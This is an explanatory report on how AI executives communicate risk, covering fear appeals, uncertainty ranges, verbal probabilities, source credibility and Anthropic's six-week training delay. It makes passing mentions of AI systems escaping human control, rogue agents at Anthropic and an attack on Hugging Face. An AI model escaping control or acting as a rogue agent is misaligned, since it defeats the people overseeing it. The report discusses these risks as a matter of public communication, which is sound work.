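Bigsby and Albarracín advise anyone who writes a fear appeal to always say that the recommended response works. That is easy with a tetanus vaccine, but with AI it creates a temptation to overpromise, because a false or exaggerated promise would probably persuade people as well as a true one. An honest executive can recommend some actions but has to be modest about what they will achieve.

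An AI leader could tell students that, in payroll data, young people's employment has fallen behind mainly in work where AI replaces tasks. Students can use that when they choose a course or a first job. The leader shouldn't tell them that learning to use AI will keep them employed, because the data describe the recent past and don't show what protected anyone.

An AI leader could also tell workers that they can bargain over how their employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America won limits on the use of AI in film and television writing after a long strike in 2023, though it is a strong union in an unusual industry. Few chief executives will want to advise people to join a union, but a leader who leaves out bargaining for that reason is withholding one of the few responses that frightened workers seem interested in.

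The speaker could recommend that voters ask their representative to support a particular measure, such as mandatory testing of the most powerful models or insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. Amodei has proposed both. Contacting a representative is a single act, which suits a fear appeal. The speaker could truthfully say that testing can find some dangerous abilities before a company releases a model, but not that it would remove the risk of extinction, since a test can miss things and nobody knows how to rule out every way an AI system might escape control.

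He could also remind them that countries have dealt with a frightening global problem before. In 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is now slowly recovering. The comparison is encouraging, but it is imperfect because industry found affordable substitutes for those chemicals, while AI companies and governments have much stronger reasons to keep developing AI.

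Some listeners can do far more than voters. A minister can order an inquiry or draft a law, and the head of an AI company can delay a model. If Witte is right, a frightening forecast should do more good with them, because they have less reason to feel helpless. Executives can also announce what their own companies will do, as Anthropic did when it promised to give outside evaluators access. Such an announcement gives the public evidence that somebody is dealing with the danger, without asking them to act.

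All of this assumes that findings about health carry over to politics, which researchers have barely tested. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' review, messages on other subjects did as well as health messages (0.31 against 0.28 standard deviations), so fear can work outside health. But doing something about your own teeth or driving is very different from demanding a law. The AI experiments so far have mostly compared one kind of message with another, and they haven't varied the threat and the response separately, which Peters and colleagues required.

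Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly give people a mild or a frightening forecast about AI, then show half of each group a specific policy and evidence that it would work. If the policy information increased the effect of the frightening forecast by 0.22 standard deviations, the difference between Tannenbaum and colleagues' two averages, they would need about 650 people in each of the four groups, or 2,600 in all, to detect the increase reliably. They would need more if they measured real signatures or letters to politicians, because few people sign or write.

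## Does admitting uncertainty cost a speaker trust?

Speakers who give a range around a figure usually lose little or no trust. Those who say only that the figure "could be higher or lower" tend to lose somewhat more, and those who admit that nobody can know how bad things could get may also lose more. An honest AI executive would often have to make that last admission. However, researchers have mostly tested statements about statistics, vaccines, epidemics and sea levels. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the uncertainty in an AI forecast.

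### What a speaker can be unsure about

Today's unemployment rate is uncertain because statisticians survey only a sample of households. The true rate is probably a little above or below the published one, and statisticians can estimate the likely size of the error.

A forecast from a model is less certain, because the model may leave out something important. During the pandemic, modellers published curves of future infections and deaths under various assumptions, and the accuracy of the curves depended on those assumptions. Nguyen (2024) argued that before modellers present such raw output to governments as a projection of the real world, they should use expert judgement to translate it and then state how confident they are. Climate scientists did this in the fifth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

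Forecasters have no past cases or tested model for an unprecedented event, such as AI systems escaping human control, so any probability they give for it only summarises an argument.

Experts may also disagree. A listener who hears two economists give conflicting forecasts can't be sure of either, even if each economist is confident.

Speakers can easily present one kind of uncertainty as another. When Amodei said in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20%, he was giving his own judgement about something that had never happened, but the range looked like a statistical margin of error.

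### Ranges and vague caveats

The most careful tests concern measured facts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. For unemployment, one group saw only the number of people out of work, 1,484,000. Another also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

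On a seven-point scale, people who saw the single number rated its trustworthiness at 4.52, compared with 4.31 for those who saw the range and 3.51 for those who read the vague caveat. The difference between the single number and the range was not statistically significant.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test during the pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). In the spring of 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some read only that figure, while others also read a range of 10% to 34% or a vague caveat. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read either the number of daily deaths over the past week (about 555) or a forecast for the coming week (about 591).

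These are the effects on trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving a single number:

| Study | Range: trust in the number | Range: trust in its source | Caveat: trust in the number | Caveat: trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | Not significant | −0.19 | −0.09 |
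| Kerr and colleagues, UK | +0.07 (not significant) | Not significant | −0.25 | Not significant |

Giving a range lowers trust in the number by at most 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding a vague caveat lowers it by 5 to 14 points. The standard deviation is 25 points.

Some of the lost trust in the number is reasonable. Someone who learns that a figure is imprecise should rely on it a little less, which is why statisticians publish ranges. Speakers have more reason to worry about whether people trust them, and the ranges hardly affected that. Van der Bles and colleagues think a range seems precise enough that people don't take the admission as a sign of incompetence. A vague caveat leaves readers to guess how large the error might be.

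Readers didn't notice any uncertainty when the researchers only added "estimated" or "around" to a number, so an executive who says that AI will remove "an estimated" number of jobs hasn't told most people that the number may be wrong. A range also works better with a best guess, which Amodei's 10–20% lacked. People who read that unemployment had fallen by "between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted the figure less than people who read that it had fallen by 116,000. Adding the range to the 116,000 didn't lower trust.

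These results also held outside the laboratory. In October 2019, 1,531 readers of a BBC article saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as 3.9% with the word "estimated" added, or as 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

The result most relevant to AI leaders concerns the forecast of future deaths. People considered it less certain than the current figure, even when neither came with a range, but trusted it just as much. That is encouraging, but the forecast was for one week ahead in an epidemic that scientists were tracking daily, while AI executives talk about the next five or ten years.

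Reviews of the wider research mostly agree that admitting uncertainty does little harm to trust. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of the 28, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These results also count against the hope that admitting uncertainty will make a speaker seem more honest. Kerr and colleagues never found an increase in trust either, though some studies of earthquakes and climate change have.

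The closest recent test on AI is *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which studied warnings about the risks of using chatbots for health information. The 384 people who saw structured warnings trusted the chatbots less than the 116 who saw none, by 0.45 standard deviations. That may have been the right response, since chatbots do make mistakes about health. But the warnings were about the reliability of the source itself, so the study doesn't show how people would react to an executive who admits doubts about a particular prediction.

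### When nobody can set an upper limit

Sea-level forecasts resemble AI forecasts more than unemployment statistics do, because they look decades ahead and depend on what people do in the meantime. Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes an experiment by Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and others with a nationally representative sample of 1,174 Americans. Some participants read only that scientists expected the seas to rise about 4 feet over the next century. Others also read a worst case of 7 feet, and others read both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

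In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019), the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read the best and worst cases than among those who read only a single estimate. Giving only the worst case did not produce this gain.

Half of the participants then also read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This erased the gain, and the share with high trust fell to 4.9 percentage points below that of people who had read only the single estimate.

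If the six combinations of texts went to equal groups, each group had about 196 people, and both differences, of 5 to 8 points, are near the limit of what can be distinguished from chance with groups that small. The storm-surge statement admitted that scientists couldn't put a number on part of the danger, but it also made the danger sound worse. Some people may have reacted against the more alarming message rather than the admission.

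In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe explains that the research started from the "confidence heuristic", people's tendency to find confident speakers more persuasive. Howe expected forecasts to be an exception because nobody expects complete certainty about the future. People who read that tomorrow's high will be 67°F already assume it could be a few degrees off. On this view, a range confirms what they already suspected, while the storm-surge statement shows them that the forecasters themselves don't know where the limits are.

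This suggests that executives could easily improve their forecasts about jobs by giving a best guess and both ends of the range. For example, an executive could say that he expects 9% unemployment by 2030 but that it could be as low as 4% or as high as 20% (all invented numbers), instead of saying that it could reach 10–20%. Everybody could then see if he was wrong.

Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to communicate because much of the uncertainty can't be quantified, as with storm surges. Howe suggests that scientists emphasise uncertainty with predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with what they can't quantify. That is sensible advice if the unquantified part is small. An AI executive who followed it might have to leave out most of what he doesn't know, and would then keep trust he hadn't earned. It is reasonable for people to trust him a little less after he admits that nobody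 can put limits on the danger.

Little research examines how to admit uncertainty well. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues observe in *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) that researchers know a good deal about how people react to uncertainty in numbers but little about how they react to deeper, more subjective doubts.

The best argument for overconfidence comes from the pandemic. In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner of Cornell University ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Despite its headline, Cornell's account, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), reports that messages presenting the most alarming projections without their uncertainty increased support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science. Kreps and Kriner, who also tested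 how people respond when new findings force scientists to reverse course, warned that this gain could turn into a backlash if the projections proved wrong, which is a reason for executives not to take the result as permission to drop caveats.

Reports of the study conflict on whether admitting uncertainty lowered trust. Kreps told Cornell that leaders could acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. According to Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study*, people trusted the science less when politicians made the uncertainty clear. Kerr and colleagues also cite the paper as finding that a range of possible future deaths lowered trust in scientists compared with a single number. The experiments at least suggest that giving a range around an alarming forecast can lower trust.

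### Losing support and keeping trust

Speakers who are open about drawbacks can gain trust even as they lose agreement. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested different ways of describing COVID-19 vaccines on 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, stating the drawbacks openly made people less willing to get vaccinated but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance that played down the drawbacks lowered both willingness and trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

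An executive who campaigns for mandatory testing of AI models is in a similar position. If he admits that tests can miss dangerous abilities, he may lose some supporters, but those who remain will know what they are supporting. The result should also worry executives who would rather talk about benefits, because promising new jobs without saying who might lose theirs is the kind of vague reassurance that did worst.

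The comparison is limited because people generally expect health authorities to be on their side, and they may give less credit for candour to a company that sells the product it is warning about.

Openness may also affect believers and doubters differently. British researchers compared a message urging people to get vaccinated with one that set out the benefits, risks and gaps in the evidence. The Harvard Chan School reports that people trusted the two messages equally overall, but those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine trusted the balanced one slightly more. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) similarly expected that people whose beliefs already fit the evidence would lose trust when a speaker added doubts. van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they tested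 a contested statistic on EU migration to the UK, so the effect may depend on the topic.

If it does apply to AI, an executive who adds caveats may disappoint people who are already alarmed but get sceptics to listen. That would be worthwhile, since he still has to persuade the sceptics.

Who raises the doubts also seems to matter. Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* summarises a 2022 paper by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke in which researchers seemed more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty in their own work, but people trusted the work less when outside scientists pointed it out. An executive who expects critics to attack the weak points of a forecast probably does better to mention them first.

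Giving a range may also protect a speaker if results later disappoint. Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed 2,165 people in December 2020 about a hypothetical vaccine. They found that stating a range for its safety and effectiveness didn't lower people's belief in the figures or their intention to take the vaccine. The range also softened their reaction when the results were worse than expected but still within it.

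### What readers take "very likely" to mean

Executives rarely give ranges. They say that something "could" happen or is "likely", and listeners hear very different things.

The IPCC tried to solve this problem by defining its words. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues tested whether the public understood the words that way. They asked almost 11,000 people, in 17 languages, to read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probability that each was meant to convey (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*).

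One of the sentences said it was "very likely that hot extremes, heat waves, and heavy precipitation events" would keep becoming more frequent. The scientists meant that the probability was over 90%, but according to Fordham University, most readers thought it was around 70%. The typical reader therefore thought there was about a 30% chance that the scientists were wrong, at least three times the chance they had meant to convey.

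Half of the participants saw the same sentences with the numbers included, so this one read "very likely (greater than 90%)". Across the two sentences that used the phrase, about 37% of estimates were within the official range when the numbers were included, compared with about 19% when they were not. The numbers helped in every country, but nearly two thirds of the estimates were still outside the range printed in the sentence.

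Some readers probably doubted the claim itself and gave their own estimate instead of the scientists'. The definitions are also confusing, because anything "very likely" also counts as "likely". And the IPCC uses its words more strictly than most people do. When Budescu and colleagues redefined the four terms to match ordinary usage, about 40% of Australian and British estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% within the official ones.

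Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with 924 people and statements from US intelligence reports, such as a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate. They asked participants for a lowest and a highest probability, then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

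The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the numbers followed in brackets. Linking to a table of definitions or putting them in a pop-up box helped much less. In one of Budescu's experiments, people opened the linked table only one time in eight. A company that explains its terms on a web page should expect few people to read the explanation.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* warns that when people see probabilities expressed only in words, they underestimate high ones and overestimate low ones. An executive who calls human extinction "very unlikely", meaning 2%, may therefore alarm people more than if he had said "about 2%". One who calls large job losses "very likely" may alarm them less than he intends.

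Even official definitions of "likely" differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. AI companies have no shared scale. When Amodei wrote in June 2026 of a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss, some readers may have taken it to mean 20% and others 60%.

### A 10% chance of an enormous loss

Words for probability become even less reliable when the outcome is terrible. In a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of the 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less. One thought it could apply when 8 slopes out of 100 would avalanche. The researchers suspect that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high, because an avalanche can kill. An AI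 researcher who calls extinction "a serious possibility" may be using words the same way, and listeners can't tell whether "serious" describes the odds or the outcome.

A speaker should give a number, but people can react to the same number in opposite ways. Most people would leave their umbrella at home if the chance of rain was 10%, but almost no one would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. They understand the probability equally well in both cases, but they have far more to lose on the plane. Someone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may dismiss the risk as they would the rain, because 90% sounds safe, or take it as seriously as the plane crash.

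Evan Hubinger's figure, "more than 10%" over the next decade, also has no upper limit. Taken literally, it covers both 11% and 60%. Like the worst-case-only message in Howe's experiment, it gives only one end of the range and leaves listeners to imagine the other. He would have been clearer if he had added a best guess, an upper limit and, in the same sentence, the condition about safeguards that the headlines dropped.

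Many researchers would say that any single probability for an event like extinction is false precision. They could give a range, such as 1% to 20%, but a range of probabilities is harder to understand than a range of sea levels. People can eventually check whether the sea rose by an amount inside the range, but nobody can check a probability of extinction that way.

A range of probabilities expresses how much the speaker's opinion might change with better evidence. Suppose he thinks that 1% and 20% are equally good estimates. For a decision he has to make today, his probability is the average of the two:

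(0.01 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.105

That is about 10%, the same as if he had been sure of 10% all along. The width of the range matters instead for deciding whether to pay for research that could show which end is right. Listeners misread the range if they take only the 1% ("they admit it's tiny") or only the 20% ("it could be one in five"). A speaker can prevent this by giving the middle figure first and explaining what would raise or lower it.

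Experiments only partly show how people react to a very wide range. Van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of a range around an unemployment figure, and this made little difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, perhaps because they didn't know how wide such a range normally is. Kerr and colleagues cite other studies in which very wide ranges lowered trust.

Reactions also vary between people. In older research on environmental health risks, reviewed by van der Bles and others in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. A study can therefore find an average effect near zero even when some people trust the speaker more and others trust the speaker less. None of these studies tested a range for the chance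 that a new technology will kill everybody, so they don't show how people would react to an executive who gave one.

### Reporting experts who disagree

A wide range can also hide a disagreement. In 2022, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, and months of debate barely changed either group's view. A speaker who says that experts put the chance "between 0.4% and 3%" makes it sound as if they all shared the same doubts.

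*The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* (Benjamin and Budescu, 2018) reports experiments in which people saw forecasts of sea-level rise from experts who were precise but contradicted each other, experts who agreed but were imprecise, or experts who both disagreed and were imprecise. Speakers should make clear which kind of uncertainty they are reporting, because listeners can ask who has the better argument or record when experts disagree, but can only wait for better evidence when experts agree on a wide range.

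Admitting uncertainty doesn't seem to make a speaker less credible. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles. Disagreement among experts or data sources shifted people's attitudes slightly away from the message, by 0.12 standard deviations, but didn't affect how credible they found it. Margins of error and similar technical doubts had much the same effect. When communicators admitted gaps in knowledge, people found them very slightly more credible, by 0.09 standard deviations.

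Journalists covering climate change learned to avoid false balance, in which a programme invites one scientist who accepts human-caused warming and one who denies it, as if scientists were evenly split. The same format misleads in a different way on AI, where no view has near-unanimous expert support. A debate between a worried researcher and an unworried one doesn't show viewers how many people agree with each, or how many hold views in between. But an article headlined "experts warn" that quotes only people who signed the extinction statement creates a false consensus.

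A speaker can express uncertainty by describing how expert estimates are distributed. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), roughly 40% of the researchers in the largest survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%. An executive could cite that figure and add that most of the researchers put the chance at 10% or lower. That statement would be accurate, though people who want more warnings and people who want fewer would each dislike part of it.

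He could also explain why the experts differ. The same 2025 survey found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried. Not knowing these ideas may make experts less worried, but it may also be that worried people are more likely to read about safety.

On jobs, the reasons are easier to state, because the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey differed mainly over how the economy would respond to AI. Amodei could therefore say that most economists expect far less unemployment than he does, then explain why he thinks employers will cut staff faster than they have with earlier technologies. His listeners would know that his view is unusual and which part of his argument to examine.

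## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Few Americans trust business leaders to be honest about AI, and about twice as many trust scientists. This suggests that executives are poor messengers, although people sometimes believe a speaker they distrust, especially when the message seems to go against the speaker's own interests. Researchers have studied this effect with criminals, climate scientists and owners of solar panels as the speakers, but hardly at all with messages about AI.

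### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists call how expert and trustworthy an audience considers a speaker "source credibility." Expertise and trustworthiness are separate qualities, since a mechanic can know what is wrong with a car and still lie about it to sell new brakes.

In a 1951 experiment at Yale, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles but named different sources. One article forecast whether television would close cinemas by 1955, and students were told it came from either *Fortune* magazine or a gossip columnist. Right after reading, students' opinions moved further towards the articles with credible sources. Four weeks later the source no longer made a difference, partly because students had come round to messages they had at first discounted. Later researchers found that this happens only under certain conditions. If it happens with AI forecasts,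 people may remember the claim that half of entry-level office jobs are at risk but forget that it came from someone who sells AI.

The heads of AI companies are experts on the technology. They see new models before the public does, and in Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts of the technology were the most accurate. They have no such advantage in predicting what employers will do with the models, as Altman found out. They also profit if people think AI is powerful, so listeners have a reason to doubt them even about the technology.

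### What the polls measure

In August 2026 CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best with 35%, according to TechSpot. Altman had 31%, Musk 30%, Amodei 24% and Karp, in last place, 19%. The sample was 1,088 people, and a majority distrusted every leader on the list, as Lahiri reported in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*

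Amodei has warned more loudly than anyone else on that list and came seventh out of nine, so his warnings evidently haven't won over young people. But each leader's trust and distrust shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that respondents had to pick one or the other. Someone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have picked distrust. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, found that around three quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in the spring. Nadella may lead partly because people know Microsoft.

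Trust in companies is also low, and it is falling fastest among the young. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among people under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 59% distrusted companies on AI and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it.

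Only one of these polls asked about honesty, which matters most for a forecast. In October 2025 the public relations firm Edelman asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries whom they trusted to tell them the truth about generative AI. These are the percentages from Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025):

| Whom people trust | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
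|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone like me | 78 | 87 | 62 | 68 | 68 |
| Scientists or AI researchers | 72 | 87 | 55 | 60 | 53 |
| My CEO (asked of employees) | 67 | 83 | 46 | 52 | 50 |
| CEOs | 54 | 83 | 33 | 32 | 27 |
| Government leaders | 38 | Not asked | 29 | 28 | 24 |

American employees trust their own chief executive almost twice as much as Americans trust chief executives in general. So a forecast about jobs at an insurance company might be better coming from its chief executive than from Amodei. The forecast would have to be candid, though. In the same poll, 70% of Americans thought business leaders were probably not fully honest with employees about job cuts.

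Scientists are trusted more than business leaders almost everywhere. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026), 77% of Americans were at least fairly confident that scientists serve the public interest, compared with 36% for business leaders. But Democrats trust scientists much more than Republicans do (90% against 65%), according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that views of AI itself aren't polarised in that way. If scientists became the main voice on AI risk, views of it might also divide by party.

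A company could also have its researchers give the warning instead of its CEO. In a survey of 26 countries, Edelman (2024) found that 66% of respondents trusted a company's technical experts to tell the truth about new technologies, while 51% trusted CEOs. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, may therefore be a more credible messenger than its CEO, Dario Amodei.

A good part of the public apparently suspects AI companies of saying too little about risks, but these polls don't show whether people think executives exaggerate. Laughlin found that a third of Americans said the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risks, and only 13% said they are upfront about them. Laughlin's list of statements included none about overstating the risks, so we can't compare the two complaints. Only 12% called the leaders of AI companies generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% said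 that untrustworthy people ran the companies. At least 60% agreed with neither statement.

### Motives for giving a warning

The best-known suspicion is that AI leaders' warnings are advertisements. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes this case well in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that companies with such enormous valuations have to be selling something enormously powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. If AI could do that, it would also seem capable of routine work such as answering emails. Serazio grants that the danger may be real and that the speakers may not intend a sales pitch.

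His own research suggests a reply. He has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and he says they show it organising book clubs and helping children write fan letters. AI companies make their product look harmless when they advertise to consumers, which suggests that their marketers don't think talk of catastrophe attracts customers. The advertisement theory is more plausible for forecasts about jobs, because employers buy AI too. An employer who hears that AI can do the work of half of entry-level office staff can work out how many salaries he might save.

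Another theory is that the warnings are aimed at investors. Axios wrote in the spring that describing AI as dangerous supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which is a good message for raising money. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the talk was partly fundraising and partly the companies "justifying their existence", with perhaps a little ego. Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February, and by October both it and OpenAI were considering share sales that could value each at around a trillion dollars.

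But frightening talk also hurts investors, because it encourages regulation. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. A company preparing to sell shares therefore also has a reason to sound calm. Altman and, to some extent, Amodei softened their forecasts about jobs in May 2026, and the softer forecasts are as open to suspicion as the original ones. So are Huang's reassurances, since he sells the chips. If self-interested executives are as likely to reassure as to warn, neither kind of statement is evidence of self-interest.

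People who suspect a plot to shut out rivals have the most specific argument. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost $50 million a year (an invented figure). That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half for a start-up that brings in $100 million. David Sacks used the phrase "regulatory capture" about Amodei's November 2026 legislative proposals, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

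Musk and Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down doesn't help him much. They are his rivals, but they already run huge companies, and the losers would be newcomers and developers of free, open models. His better reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies, and that his proposals would also bind Anthropic, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anyone can check who a proposed law would cover without knowing its author's motives.

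The digital rights group Fight for the Future takes roughly this approach. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), its director, Evan Greer, distrusts almost everything the executives say but believes them about the danger. Greer wants strict regulation, written with independent experts and affected communities, that doesn't entrench the largest companies. So a speaker can convince people of the risk even if they distrust his motives.

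The executives may also believe their own warnings. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI model to sell then. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic started the September debate, wrote that the people building AI really do believe it could kill everyone and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He was leaving the company, so he had less reason than Amodei to advertise it.

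Sincere people can still be wrong. Like the AI experts in the surveys, they may have chosen their field because of what they already believed about AI, a bias unrelated to money.

### Speaking against one's own interest

People give more weight to a statement when they think the speaker would have preferred to say the opposite. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview about the power of the courts. Some were told the speaker was a career criminal, others that he was a respected official. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger ones.

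*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, argues that a speaker's persuasiveness depends partly on why listeners think he holds his position. They may suspect that his background has distorted his view of the facts (a knowledge bias) or that he is telling his audience what it wants to hear (a reporting bias). Participants in their experiment read a politician's speech that took the environmental side in a dispute over pollution. The speech persuaded them more if they had expected him to favour business, because they then attributed his position to the facts.

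The effect of an executive's warning depends on what the listener expects. Someone who assumes that every boss praises his product will find Amodei's forecast surprising and may take it more seriously. But listeners who have heard for three years that doom is a sales pitch, or who know Anthropic as the company that worries about safety, will expect the forecast and have no reason to be impressed by it.

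Amodei's proposal for a token tax is more specific than a forecast and could cost him more, because the tax would take a share of Anthropic's revenue. Asking the government to tax your company goes against your interests much more clearly than forecasting that your product will be very powerful. An executive who wants people to believe his forecast about jobs would do well to mention the tax alongside it.

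Disclosing one's own bad news also helps, at least in court. In a 1993 study of mock trials, Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle found that jurors judged a defendant less harshly when his own lawyer revealed his criminal record than when the prosecutor did. Lawyers call this stealing thunder. In a later experiment, the advantage disappeared once the opposing lawyer told jurors that the disclosure was a tactic. AI executives face the same problem, because critics keep telling the public that their warnings are a tactic.

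It matters whether an executive is disclosing his own company's failure or a rival's. The attack on Hugging Face, which helped prompt Amodei's September essay, was OpenAI's failure. According to TechSpot, Anthropic had also had trouble with rogue agents. An executive risks nothing by announcing a rival's accident, so the courtroom finding would apply only if Amodei started with Anthropic's.

### Paying a price

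Speakers can show that they believe their own words by making a sacrifice that would otherwise make little sense. The best research on such sacrifices comes from energy and climate. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked Americans to read about climate researchers who advised the public to save energy. In their 2016 paper, readers found researchers who used a lot of energy themselves much less credible and were less willing to follow their advice. In 2019 the same team found that a communicator's own carbon footprint also affected support for the policies he recommended. Researchers who had once used a lot of energy but had cut back regained most of the lost credibility.

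Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018). They studied a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns, where volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 63% more households than those who hadn't. Keen volunteers might both buy panels and work harder, so the researchers also ran three survey experiments with 1,805 people. When the volunteer had installed panels, participants were more willing to do the same and inferred that the volunteer believed in the benefits.

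A climate advocate can install solar panels to show that he believes his own warnings. An AI executive has no obvious equivalent. He can't abstain from AI while running an AI company, so he looks like a climate scientist with a private jet. He can develop AI more slowly or give up revenue, but that should count for less if an executive who didn't believe the warning would have done the same.

As an invented example, suppose a listener thinks an executive is as likely to be sincere about his warning as not. Suppose also that 40% of sincere executives would delay a new model, but only 10% of insincere ones would. If the executive delays a model, the listener should be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%, sure that he is sincere. If delaying does the company little harm and 30% of insincere executives would do it for the publicity, the listener should be only 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%, sure.

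### Anthropic's six weeks

The dispute over Anthropic's delay is mostly about which of those two cases applies. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the initial large-scale training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

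Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The small effect isn't surprising, because smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay.

Critics can fairly use that estimate to argue that the delay doesn't make the world much safer. It is weaker evidence about Amodei's sincerity, because the benefit to the world doesn't show how much the delay costs Anthropic. Six weeks could be expensive for a company whose customers can switch to OpenAI or Google, and holding back new models probably costs more than the training delay. But Anthropic can use the time for research, and investors may value a reputation for caution. Nobody outside the company can put a figure on the cost, though outside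 evaluators with employee-like access could confirm that the delay took place.

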